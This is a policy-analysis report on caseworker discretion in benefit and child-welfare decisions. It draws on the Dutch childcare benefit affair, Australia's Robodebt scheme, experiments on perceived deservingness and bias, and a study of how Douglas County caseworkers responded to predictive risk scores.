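The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European states, examined the Dutch childcare benefit affair at the request of the Dutch parliament. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) explains that, under a 2005 law, parents bought childcare from registered providers and the tax administration paid part of the cost in advance, with minimal checks. Parents had to pay the rest themselves. The tax administration verified the facts afterwards, sometimes years later, and reclaimed what it had overpaid.

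The tax administration took an all-or-nothing approach. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full contribution, she lost the benefit for the whole year, even if she had acted in good faith. A ministerial decision in the Staatscourant (2019), the Dutch official gazette, gives an example. A childcare provider bills a parent for €10,000. She receives €9,000 in advances and should contribute €1,000, but she pays the provider only €9,500 in total. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she must repay the full €9,000. Under the proportional method that replaced it, her benefit is 90 per cent of the €9,500 she paid, or €8,550, so she must repay €450.

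Article 26 of the 2005 law provided that when a revision led to an amount to be recovered, the person concerned "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". Officials read this as an order to reclaim everything. But the sentence concerns what the parent owes once there is an amount to recover, and it doesn't expressly forbid the agency to reclaim less. The €9,000 debt came from an earlier step, the calculation of her entitlement when she had paid €9,500 out of €10,000, and the sentence contains no rule for that calculation. The strict all-or-nothing approach therefore did not follow from the literal text alone.

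In 2009 the tax administration asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, about parents caught up in fraudulent arrangements by childminding agencies. He advised setting a lower benefit for parents who had not paid their contribution and then assessing each case individually. According to the Venice Commission, the administration did not follow this advice. Case managers warned of the effects of its policies, but senior managers either did not receive the warnings or ignored them. In 2017 the administration's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, described serious problems in a memo that parliament did not see in full until December 2020.

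Some parents won in the lower courts. The tax administration appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, which ruled in its favour. Article 3:4 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act creates a general duty to weigh the interests involved and avoid disproportionate results, but a statute can limit that duty, and the Division held that the benefits law did. Its president, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, later defended the old case law by arguing that the provisions were mandatory and that parliament had provided no usable hardship clause. In 2019, officials advising on the affair still thought that the law and the judgments left very little room, and warned against looking for a "mouse hole" in them.

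The affair also involved a self-learning model that, according to the Venice Commission, selected suspicious applications for checks and used citizenship as one of its indicators. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced whose papers officials examined, but it did not produce the all-or-nothing approach. A caseworker could have spared a parent the check by setting aside a high risk score. Once an official had found the missing €500, however, the strict reading applied regardless of how the case had been selected.

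The Division changed its interpretation of the childcare law in two judgments on 23 October 2019. One, annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), concerned a mother of five on a minimum income, from whom the tax administration wanted to reclaim €34,566 for 2010. It had paid the advances into the account of a childminding agency, two of whose people were later convicted over false applications, including hers, and hardly any of the childcare had taken place. The Division now held that Article 26 obliges the parent to pay but does not compel the tax administration to reclaim the full amount. The administration therefore had discretion and had to weigh the interests involved. The Division considered it disproportionate to reclaim everything from a victim of the fraud, so it annulled the decision because its reasoning was inadequate and gave the administration 26 weeks to decide again. Drahmann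 and Jongkind report that the other judgment interpreted the childcare law as allowing benefit for a parent who had paid only part of the costs.

Parliament had not changed Article 26. In 2015, a caseworker who waived part of the mother's debt would have exceeded her power as the highest court then understood it. After October 2019, an official who refused to consider waiving any of it would have failed to exercise a discretion. Whether an override is lawful can therefore depend on the date of a judgment, and a caseworker who thinks her agency has misread a statute may be right years before any court agrees.

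The Venice Commission concluded that the law had never required the strict reading. Van Ettekoven, however, thought the new reading was hard to reconcile with the text and called it a drastic remedy that judges could not simply repeat. He has a point about Article 26, whose drafters probably did mean parents to repay what they had not been entitled to. His defence is weaker on the calculation of entitlement, because the State Advocate had seen room for a lower benefit and an individual assessment ten years earlier, and the court itself had told officials in its case law that there was no room.

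### Hardship clauses since the affair

The Council of State's other division, which advises on bills, had warned against passing the 2005 law without a hardship clause. The Council for the Judiciary pointed out that such a clause could cause frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a clause that covered only the effects of the test on assets, so it did not help a parent who was €500 short. According to the Venice Commission, parliament widened the clause in 2020 and added a hardship scheme. Government guidance on the discretion found in 2019 lists special circumstances such as fraud by a childcare provider without the parent's knowledge, or a missing signature that the parent can no longer obtain.

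The 2019 judgments allowed flexibility in some of the scheme's rules, but in September 2020 the Division held that another provision, Article 1.6(3) of the Childcare Act, allows no exceptions to its conditions. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021), who annotated the judgment, comment that it shows the courts will not test this provision for proportionality unless the legislature adds a clause that lets them. A caseworker may therefore soften some of the benefit's rules, but not this one.

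A discretionary clause can also have almost no effect in practice. Other Dutch social security laws have long let agencies forgo reclaiming money for an "urgent reason", but claimants who relied on this hardly ever succeeded, and one member of parliament called the clause a dead letter. A bill on social security enforcement would say more about what counts as an urgent reason. Under the amended text published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, urgent reasons include cases where the harm to the person would be disproportionate to the purposes of the decision. The lower house passed the bill on 2 July 2026, according to a voting list from the Eerste Kamer, and it then went to the senate. In *Motie van de leden Ceder en Neijenhuis*, Ceder and Neijenhuis (2026) describe the bill as writing existing case law into statute. They also call agencies' internal checks on proportionality an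 important part of legal certainty, which is sensible because most people never reach a court.

The bill does not cover childcare benefit, which falls under the separate law on income-related allowances. A broader bill to strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act has moved more slowly. In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament in June that the government would revise important parts of it and introduce it in stages, to take more account of what the agencies can manage. Their capacity is a real constraint, because someone has to read the file, hear the parent and write down reasons, and an agency that has automated its decisions may no longer employ enough people to do it.

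Compensation for the affected families was still unfinished in late 2026. In September, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation chosen by four in five claimants was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675 to keep the government's end-of-2027 target within reach. The minister responsible is Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo. On 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government questions about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

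### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not follow a fairly clear legal rule, whereas the Dutch courts had approved the strict reading for years. Under Australian social security law, entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the benefits agency, Centrelink, compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Where the two differed and the person did not supply better information, the system divided the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

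Take a simplified benefit of 500 a fortnight. A claimant may earn 100 without losing anything, and above that she loses 50 cents for each dollar earned. If $x$ is her income in a fortnight, her benefit is

$$b(x)=\begin{cases}500 & \text{if } x\le 100\\ 500-0.5\,(x-100) & \text{if } 100<x<1100\\ 0 & \text{if } x\ge 1100\end{cases}$$

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and receives 500 in benefits in each. She has reported everything correctly. The tax office knows only that she earned 26,000 in the year, which averages 1,000 a fortnight.

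| | Income per fortnight while on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit paid per fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 5,850 |

Averaging produces a false debt of 5,850 because it moves half of her wages into months when she had none. It causes no error if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It also gives the right total if someone is on benefit all year and their fortnightly earnings always stay between 100 and 1,100, because the benefit then falls at a constant rate as earnings rise. But many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, or claim for only part of a year, and for them the average is a poor guide to what they earned in any particular fortnight.

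Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches by hand. They could ask employers for payroll records, which the department had legal powers to demand, though they sometimes used averaging as a last resort. The automated version that began in 2016 passed this work to benefit recipients, who had to find payslips that could be more than five years old. The early letters did not give the telephone number of the team handling the reviews. If a recipient reached an officer and had her payslips, the officer could enter the real figures and the debt might shrink or disappear, but this was a correction rather than an override.

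When there were no payslips, a caseworker who knew the law should have concluded that the agency had no evidence of a debt for any particular fortnight, and declined to raise one. The procedure used the average instead. In many cases the system raised a debt without any officer examining the file, so there was nobody to override it. Where an officer did examine the file, overriding the system would have upheld the law. In 2017 one officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department to warn that the scheme was producing false debts, but it continued for more than two years afterwards.

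The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. The commission found that the proposal to cabinet did not mention the averaging or the need to change the law. A private law firm's draft advice in 2018 also went against the scheme, and the department left it as a draft. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. It made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government that would let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms.

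Claimants could win on appeal. In several cases in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling removed one person's debt but did not change the tool. The government conceded that averaged income was not proof in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a month after the Dutch Council of State had changed its position. The Commonwealth had by then unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, as the same court found when it approved a settlement in 2021.

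## Entitlement, need and perceived deserving

The Dutch parents and the Australians with false debts disputed what they legally owed. A caseworker who overrides a tool because its result seems unfair is often thinking about other things, for example how badly the claimant needs the money or whether the claimant has earned it, and either may be legally irrelevant.

A person is legally entitled to help when she meets the conditions in the law, whatever the caseworker thinks of her. She is in need when she lacks something that a tolerable life requires, such as food, rent or care. She deserves help when others owe it to her because of something she has done or some quality she has, for example because she worked for forty years or gave up her job to nurse her mother.

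The claimant who has 10,400 in savings, with 1,500 set aside for a funeral, is in about as much need as someone with 8,900, but her savings are just over the limit. Another claimant has gambled away an inheritance, has 300 in the bank, arrives late and insults the caseworker. He is in need and legally entitled to the benefit, though he may seem to deserve it less than anyone else that day. A retired nurse with 60,000 in savings may seem the most deserving of the three, but she is neither in need nor entitled to the benefit.

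Perceived deserving is a caseworker's judgement that a person merits help, regardless of the legal criteria. It is broader than desert. Researchers usually count need as one of the things that make a person seem deserving, and this report does the same.

Lawmakers sometimes make entitlement depend on whether people are thought to deserve support. *Street-level judgements about welfare deservingness*, a study of German job centres, notes that early unemployment insurance on Bismarck's model distinguished people who had "earned" support through contributions from those who had not contributed for long enough. Modern rules that require claimants to look for work similarly base entitlement partly on effort. A caseworker who considers how hard a jobseeker is trying may therefore be applying the statute, but if the statute's only condition is a savings limit, she is adding a condition of her own.

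### Five criteria of deserving

In 2000 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot set out five criteria, known by their initials as CARIN, that people use to judge who should get public support.

| Criterion | A person seems more deserving if she | In the savings case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | is not responsible for her hardship | She did not choose when her relative would die |
| Attitude | is grateful and compliant | She thanks the caseworker and sends papers on time |
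| Reciprocity | has contributed, or is trying to | She worked for twenty years before she claimed |
| Identity | resembles the person judging | She grew up in the caseworker's town |
| Need | is badly off | Little will remain once she has paid for the funeral and the rent |

Van Oorschot was describing public opinion, and a criterion can be popular without being fair. Such criteria can have a large effect on public support. *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?* (Jilke and Tummers, 2018) cites an experiment by Petersen and colleagues in which the public was almost three times as likely to support welfare for an older man who had worked all his life as for a young man with little work experience.

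Control and need are the criteria closest to what hardship clauses cover. For example, the Dutch guidance on childcare benefit lists provider fraud, which is a matter of control. Reciprocity is a legal condition in some schemes but irrelevant in others. Attitude or identity hardly seems to justify giving public money to one person and refusing it to another in the same position, but a caseworker may easily mistake a bad attitude for a lack of effort. A man with severe depression who misses two appointments seems uncooperative, but his absences may be symptoms of the condition that puts him in need.

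Caseworkers use at least some of these criteria too. According to *Street-level judgements about welfare deservingness*, German job centre advisers decided how much to support clients and how much to demand of them partly by what the clients gave in return and how far they were responsible for their situation. *Deserving of social support?*, based on 55 interviews with German job centre staff about citizens of other EU countries, found that identity also matters. Staff saw these claimants primarily as foreigners and as less deserving than claimants born in Germany, though they could earn some legitimacy over time. A claimant who meets every legal condition may therefore still have to persuade the official that she belongs.

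### What caseworkers say they are doing

For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), the American political scientists Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors about their work. The book contrasts two accounts of frontline work. In the state-agent narrative, officials carry out policy, and the main worry is how faithfully they do it. The workers' own stories more often fitted the citizen-agent narrative, in which officials decide what kind of person is in front of them and then look for a way to treat that person accordingly. The workers still considered themselves bound by rules, but they described judging people as well, and those judgements affected how they applied the rules.

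According to Jilke and Tummers, one of the main findings is that frontline workers especially help clients they consider worthy of investment. They also describe Maynard-Moody and Leland's research on vocational rehabilitation counsellors, who help disabled people into work. These counsellors cut through red tape for clients they thought worthy, kept their cases open longer and in one instance came in at the weekend to help a client move house. Maynard-Moody and Leland wrote that "motivated clients are good clients; they are the truly deserving poor".

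The stories officials tell are good evidence of how they understand their work, but weaker evidence of what they do all day, because people remember giving up a Saturday to help one client and forget hundreds of routine renewals. A story about bending a rule for a worthy client also leaves out the client with the same problem who got no help, and whom the official may never have noticed.

In *When the State Meets the Street* (2018), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka draws on eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. He argues that we expect frontline officials to be efficient, treat clients fairly, respond to each person's needs and show respect. Each expectation is reasonable, but they can conflict. An official who lets a client finish a painful story makes the other clients in a full waiting room wait longer. She also has to decide whether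 to go out of her way for someone in particular trouble or give only as much help as she could give everybody.

Officials find it hard to fall short of these demands every day. Some keep their feelings about work separate and some burn out, but Zacka thinks that a great many unconsciously narrow their idea of the job until they can live up to it. He calls this moral specialisation. The LSE Review of Books (2018) describes the three dispositions that result:

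- *Indifference.* The official withdraws behind rules and procedures that she treats as inflexible, and misses relevant differences between clients.
- *Caregiving.* She gives a few clients a great deal of time, at the expense of others with an equal or better claim, and may become paternalistic.
- *Enforcement.* She concentrates on catching people who do not deserve help, and becomes insensitive to need.

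The three caseworkers would handle the funeral money differently. An indifferent caseworker accepts the tool's "not entitled" without asking what the savings are for. A caregiver hears about the funeral, spends the afternoon looking for an exception and leaves six other files unopened. An enforcer asks for the undertaker's invoice and checks whether there was a death. If the law has a hardship clause, some of what the caregiver and the enforcer do is useful, because caseworkers have to notice hardship and verify it. Zacka objects that each no longer sees the value of the other's work.

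If Zacka is right, a caseworker's sense that a client is deserving depends partly on how she copes with the job. Two conscientious caseworkers with the same training could read the same file and disagree, each believing her own judgment was fair. Zacka had argued in an earlier paper that officials do not resist this drift by cultivating personal virtue, since the pressures of everyday work cause it. His evidence comes from one understaffed agency, so it does not show how common each disposition is elsewhere.

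### An experiment with teachers

Observers can rarely tell which of a client's features influenced an official, because the features tend to occur together. For example, a pupil with poor marks may also seem lazy. Jilke and Tummers separated such features with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe imaginary people by several attributes and vary each one at random, independently of the others.

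Researchers have tested three kinds of cue. A person can seem deserving because she has made an effort (earned), because she is badly off (needed), or because she is likely to succeed and so is a good use of scarce time (resource). Choosing people who are likely to succeed is called creaming, and officials have a motive to do it when managers judge them by results.

The participants were 349 American teachers. Each saw three pairs of pupils and had to say which of the two they would help if they had time for only one. The profiles gave the pupil's sex, effort, achievement and ethnic background, and what the pupil wanted help with. After two teachers dropped out partway, the researchers had 2,088 rated profiles. For each attribute they estimated an average marginal component effect. For achievement, it is

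$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid \text{bottom 5\%},\,x)-\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid \text{top 5\%},\,x)\big]$$

where $x$ stands for everything else about the two pupils in the pair. The formula gives the change in a pupil's chance of being chosen when only her achievement changes, averaged over all the other combinations. The results below are in percentage points. The last column is calculated from them, on the assumption that each description appeared equally often, and uses the fact that teachers chose one pupil in every pair, or 50 per cent overall.

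| Description of the pupil | Difference from baseline | Approximate share chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of the class | baseline | 34% |
| Middle of the class | +15 | 49% |
| Bottom 5% of the class | +34 | 68% |
| Somewhat lazy | baseline | 45% |
| Neither hard-working nor lazy | +9 | 54% |
| Hard-working | +6 | 51% |
| White | baseline | 43% |
| Hispanic | +9 | 52% |
| African American | +12 | 55% |

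Girls had an advantage of about 2 points, which could be chance.

Jilke and Tummers found that need, measured by low achievement, had by far the largest effect, with no sign of creaming. They conclude that effort also counts, but teachers favoured the hard-working pupil slightly less than the one who made an average effort, so the result looks more like a penalty for laziness than a reward for hard work. They interpret the preference for minority pupils as a response to need, arguing that teachers see these groups as disadvantaged. They may be right, but the profile stated the pupil's ethnic background, and some teachers may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

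The sample was also self-selected. Of 7,500 teachers emailed, 114 responded, and the other respondents came through a newsletter. More importantly for welfare, a teacher choosing whom to help after class has no eligibility rule to apply, and spending time on struggling pupils is close to the purpose of the job. The experiment shows that officials with a free choice can lean strongly towards need, but not that a caseworker would, or should, let need override a savings limit.

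Swedish employment officers are closer to the caseworkers in question. *Deservingness and street-level decision-making* (2022), from IFAU, a Swedish government institute that evaluates labour market policy, reports two survey experiments with these officers. The officers gave more of their working time to jobseekers in greater need but were no more likely to give them a place on a training programme. This suggests that perceived need may affect how much attention people get without affecting the decision an agency records. If so, a log of overrides would miss most of the influence of perceived need.

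Compliance may benefit officials as well as clients. Jilke and Tummers cite an earlier study in which Tummers found that frontline workers who gave priority to motivated clients received higher performance ratings from their supervisors. A caseworker in such an office would learn to see motivated clients as the deserving ones, and her supervisor's ratings would reinforce that view.

### Jesper and Ahmed

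Esmark and Liengaard (2022), in *Does Ethnicity Affect Allocation of Unemployment-Related Benefits to Job Center Clients?*, tested Danish caseworkers on a decision they make in their work. The rehabilitation scheme gives people with reduced capacity for work financial support, usually for up to five years, and measures such as internships or education. A caseworker has to judge that the person cannot become self-supporting through ordinary help. This requirement is more a standard than a rule, so it leaves caseworkers considerable discretion.

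The researchers sent a survey to 5,338 caseworkers in job centres across 52 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, and 1,434 completed it. They all read the same description of a man's moderate medical condition, family, work history and wish to train as a pedagogical assistant, except that he was named Jesper in some versions and Ahmed in others. The description made him a likely candidate for rehabilitation but left room for refusal.

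Caseworkers from the ethnic majority were 5 percentage points more likely to call Jesper deserving of municipal aid than Ahmed, and 9 points more likely to agree that he should get rehabilitation, although the two cases differed only in the name. Caseworkers of Muslim background called Ahmed deserving more often than Jesper, by 76 per cent to 63. On rehabilitation, minority caseworkers were more generous to both men than their majority colleagues were. There were few minority caseworkers, and the differences in how they treated the two men could be due to chance.

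Esmark and Liengaard also asked the caseworkers how far they sympathised with the man and understood his worries. More empathy went with more approvals, but mostly for Jesper. Among majority caseworkers, the gap between the two men was wide when empathy was high and almost vanished when it was low. This counts against the hope that warmer officials will be fairer. However, the researchers measured empathy towards the particular man in the story rather than assigning it at random, so his name may already have influenced the answer.

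Belief in discrimination showed a different pattern. Among majority caseworkers who thought it highly unlikely that their municipality treated minorities worse, the estimated chance of approval was 82 per cent for Jesper and 67 per cent for Ahmed. Among those who thought it highly likely, the estimates were 78 per cent for Jesper and 85 per cent for Ahmed. Esmark and Liengaard suggest training caseworkers to recognise that discrimination can happen in their own office. This is sensible to try, but caseworkers who already hold this belief probably differ from their colleagues in other ways, so training might not produce the same result.

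Results from other countries are less consistent. Raaphorst, Ashikali and Groeneveld ran a similar experiment with 3,109 officials in various Dutch frontline organisations and found some evidence of discrimination, but they describe their findings as mixed. The 9-point gap found in Denmark may therefore not hold at other agencies.

### Sanctions and citizens of other EU countries

Caseworkers also decide whom to penalise. In a study of German benefit sanctions, Gschwind and colleagues review American research on race. In a large survey covering three major cities, Gooden (2004) found that welfare recipients who identified as Black were twice as likely to have been sanctioned as those who identified as White or Hispanic. Caseworker bias could explain this gap, but so could differences in jobs, transport, childcare or local policy, and a survey of recipients cannot easily separate these causes.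 Schram and colleagues (2009) used a survey experiment, which can separate them, and found that case managers were more inclined to sanction Hispanic recipients, among others. In Gooden's survey, Hispanic recipients were sanctioned about as often as White recipients. The bias therefore seems to depend on the place or the details of the case, and neither study alone is enough to infer its size.

*Identity- versus effort-based bureaucratic discrimination among mobile European Union citizens* (2026), by Gómez Díaz, Thomann and colleagues, is the most recent large experiment. In it, the researchers try to separate who applicants are from what they do. They showed 2,403 officials in Switzerland, Denmark, Ireland and Spain fictional requests for information from French and Bulgarian citizens. Officials, particularly those with right-wing or anti-migration views, favoured the French. But officials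 gave the strongest preference to applicants who spoke the local language fluently and were looking for work, and the researchers conclude that discrimination depends much more on what EU citizens do than on who they are.

That conclusion depends on treating fluency as a sign of effort. It often is, but a person can also speak a language well because of where she went to school, and someone who has poor hearing or has had a stroke may study hard and still speak badly. An office ought to answer a request for information whether or not the applicant is fluent. People who struggle with the language are likely to need the answer more, so officials who reward effort here overlook need.

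In an earlier German experiment, *Differential discrimination against mobile EU citizens* (Adam, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues, 2021), participants similarly preferred Dutch applicants to Romanians and fluent German speakers to people with broken German. Public administrators behaved much like the general population, so their training and professional norms had apparently done little to remove the bias. Trying to make participants feel accountable for their choices did not reduce it either. A stronger form of accountability might, for instance if a supervisor read their reasons and asked about them.

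These experiments all measure whom officials favour when they decide without a tool's recommendation. A caseworker who has to override software to act on such a preference may need to feel it more strongly, but it could still influence which cases she contests.

### When a sense of deserving tracks fairness

A caseworker can feel that someone deserves help because she knows a fact that the designers of a rule or form left out, such as the foster child's yearly depression that the Wisconsin staff knew about. Because general rules can't anticipate every hardship, an official who never felt that a result was wrong would miss hardship that a legislature would have wanted her to notice. The experiments give this some support, since teachers favoured the pupils who were furthest behind and Swedish officers spent more time on jobseekers who were worse off.

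But caseworkers can't easily tell why they feel that someone deserves help. A person who is polite, local and easy to talk to gives them much the same feeling as a person who is in trouble through no fault of her own. The majority caseworkers who approved Jesper more often than Ahmed presumably thought they were assessing a man's capacity for work.

Judgments of need and worth can favour people who are good at telling their story. Mik-Meyer and Silverman studied 23 video-recorded placement meetings in three Danish homeless shelters, where staff and homeless people negotiated, through words and body language, how needy and how worthy a person was. The homeless people had to present themselves both as active citizens who take charge of their lives and as passive clients who need help, two roles that partly conflict. A man who seems too capable may look as if he can manage without the shelter,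 and one who seems too helpless may look unwilling to try. People who can strike the balance have an advantage unrelated to how much they need shelter. Those who are confused, ashamed or new to the language are likely to do worse, though some of them need the place most.

Suppose the caseworker in the savings case is reviewing two refusals. Both claimants have 10,400 in the bank, and both have put aside 1,500 of it for a parent's funeral. The woman telephoned, cried and sent the undertaker's estimate the same day. The man wrote two lines in poor English, missed a call and did not mention the funeral until the caseworker asked. To override the tool for the woman only, the caseworker needs a difference between the two claimants that bears on the purpose of the benefit or its hardship clause. The man's missed call does not meet that test, though it would be a relevant difference if his money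 turned out to be for a holiday.

Even with one file, a caseworker can write down the fact that makes the refusal seem unfair, leaving out the claimant's name, manner and gratitude, and ask whether she would act on the same fact for a claimant she disliked. She would write that the claimant owes an undertaker 1,500, but not that the claimant has been patient with staff. She should also check the fact, since a story can be sad but false, or true but badly told. Zacka's question about what help an official could realistically give to everyone applies here too. If forty other claimants have funeral money and she can help only those who happen to reach her, the override helps one person without changing anything for the other forty.

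Consistency alone does not justify a decision. An official who favoured every fluent speaker would be consistent, but her reason would still be a bad one. Even a good reason does not create a legal power, so a caseworker who would grant both funeral claims may be impartial and still have no right to grant either.

People also disagree about which facts are relevant. Some would give a man who gambled away his inheritance a weaker claim on other people's taxes because he is responsible for his poverty. Others think a minimum income should depend only on need, because people are equally hungry whatever the cause. If a statute settles this, the caseworker's own view does not matter. But if it offers only a phrase like "unreasonably harsh", two careful and impartial officials can reach different results unless the agency publishes which circumstances count, as Davis advised.

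An agency can check for favouritism by comparing many decisions on claimants with the same recorded hardship, to see whether outcomes vary with claimants' names or how well they write. This works only if the hardship is recorded for everyone who has it. For example, a box on the form for the purpose of savings would let claimants record that their money is set aside for a funeral, even if they can't explain their circumstances well.

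## Why caseworkers depart from a recommendation or follow it

A caseworker may resist a tool because she feels that someone deserves help, or because she thinks that the tool has missed a fact, that it predicts the wrong thing, or that the decision is hers to make. Researchers mostly learn about such reasons from interviews, in which people reconstruct their earlier thinking. In one American county, however, the child welfare department filmed caseworkers as they looked at risk scores and argued about them.

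### The Douglas County meetings

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. At each meeting, a team of caseworkers reads new reports of child abuse or neglect and recommends either investigating a report (screening it in) or taking no further action (screening it out). The transcripts cover 207 reports, and the teams spent about 12 minutes on each.

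The county had just introduced a predictive tool called the Douglas County Decision Aide. It uses 460 pieces of information from child welfare and public benefit records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, compared with 35 per cent for children who scored 20. The score does not take into account the report that the team is discussing, so two children with the same history would get the same score even if one report described a serious injury and the other a missed lunch.

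The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Teams with access reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. They were instructed to consider the score before making their final decision. The transcripts therefore show what caseworkers thought before they saw the score and what they did afterwards.

Caseworkers learned in training that no score required a particular decision, so a team that screened out a report with a score of 19 was not, strictly speaking, overriding a recommendation. But caseworkers took very high scores as a reason to investigate and very low ones as a reason not to, so how they handled scores they disagreed with is good evidence of how they would handle recommendations they disagreed with.

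When a score matched the team's view, someone would remark that it "makes sense" and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers question a score that supported their decision. But a matching score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tool had used much of the same family history the team had just read, and both could make the same mistake.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". A team that could not decide about a complicated report opened the score, found an 8 and took it as equally inconclusive. An 8 placed the child near the middle of the tool's ranking of children, but it meant less than a 5 per cent chance of removal. The screen displayed these percentages next to the score, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. The county had not said what level of risk should lead to an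 investigation, so the team would have had no obvious way to use the percentage even if it had noticed it.

Scores that contradicted the team's judgment led to the most discussion but rarely changed a decision. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, heard that it was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

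The first case was a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. The team had decided to screen it out, but after they saw a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. The second case was an allegation of sexual abuse, which the team had meant to screen out because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable screening it out, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation. The score added no new information about the incident in either case. It seems to have made the team less willing to risk being wrong, and both decisions moved towards investigation.

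Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether scores and decisions went together, using a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that a team screens a report in and $s$ is the score, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s$$

They estimated $b$ at −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72. On this estimate, each extra point multiplies the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is almost no change. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.06, and with a value near either end, the odds at a score of 20 would differ several-fold from the odds at a score of 1.

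The researchers take this lack of association as confirmation that the scores seldom led caseworkers to reconsider, but the transcripts are better evidence for that. If caseworkers and the tool were picking out the same families, caseworkers would tend to investigate high-scoring families more often even without seeing the scores. The lack of an association therefore suggests that they were picking out different families, perhaps because the team was judging an incident while the score was based on a family's history. Testing whether seeing a score changes decisions requires comparing teams that saw scores with teams that did not. Eiermann and colleagues report that the wider trial did this and found suggestive evidence that teams with scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports.

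Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see the scores, so the two decisions that scores changed should not be presented as two out of 207. The researchers do not count how often a score conflicted with a team's first view, so the transcripts cannot be used to estimate an override rate. The transcripts come from one county soon after the tool arrived, when some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials. The caseworkers knew about the cameras ("this is why they're watching us"), although they did not know what the researchers wanted to find out. The county has since updated the tool, and staff who have used it for years may treat it differently.

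### Explaining away an unwelcome score

Caseworkers who disagreed with a score usually looked for the fault in the tool. They raised three kinds of objection.

One reason was that the tool relied too much on the past. In one family, a divorce seemed to have set off problems with alcohol and drugs. A caseworker thought the score was "probably low" because the only thing on record was a charge of driving under the influence, and the tool could not "catch" the recent trouble. The caseworker was right about the recent trouble, since the score left out the current report, but wrong about the charge. The tool did not use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score. The team had court records and assumed that the tool had them too.

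Caseworkers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular risk factors. One report alleged that two parents abused alcohol but added that they had "been sober for two weeks". The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol". This may have been a good guess, but nobody in the room knew how the tool weighted anything. It is also uncertain whether two weeks of sobriety makes a child much safer, and the caseworkers had no figures on it.

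The remaining objection was that the tool lacked context. In one case, the team thought old allegations against a biological parent had pushed up the score, but according to the new report, the child did not stay overnight with that parent and was living for a time with a new step-parent. A caseworker can check this fact, it bears directly on the child's safety, and the tool had no way to take it into account. The score was therefore partly based on the wrong adult, though a score based on the step-parent might not have been lower.

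These objections were often reasonable, but caseworkers raised them selectively. The tool never took the current report into account, even when the team liked its score. If that is a good reason to distrust a score of 19, it is also a reason to distrust a reassuring score of 2. Eiermann and colleagues therefore say the caseworkers made up their minds first and then rationalised the disagreement. A rationalisation can still be true, and people naturally look for an explanation only when something surprises them, but the stated objection may not be what decided the case.

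The researchers found no principled resistance to the tool. Caseworkers opened the scores as instructed, joked about them and did not seem to regard them as a threat to their authority.

### What Danish caseworkers leave out of the file

In Douglas County the missing context was in the new report, and someone could in principle have given it to the tool. But caseworkers also know things that never reach a file. Petersen's *Discretion and Public Digitalisation* (2021) includes a study, written with three colleagues, of a job centre in the Copenhagen area. The study draws on visits to the centre in 2018 and 2019, and on observations of and interviews with seven caseworkers. The municipality wanted software that would predict long-term unemployment. Caseworkers were not yet using it on real cases, but they knew it was coming.

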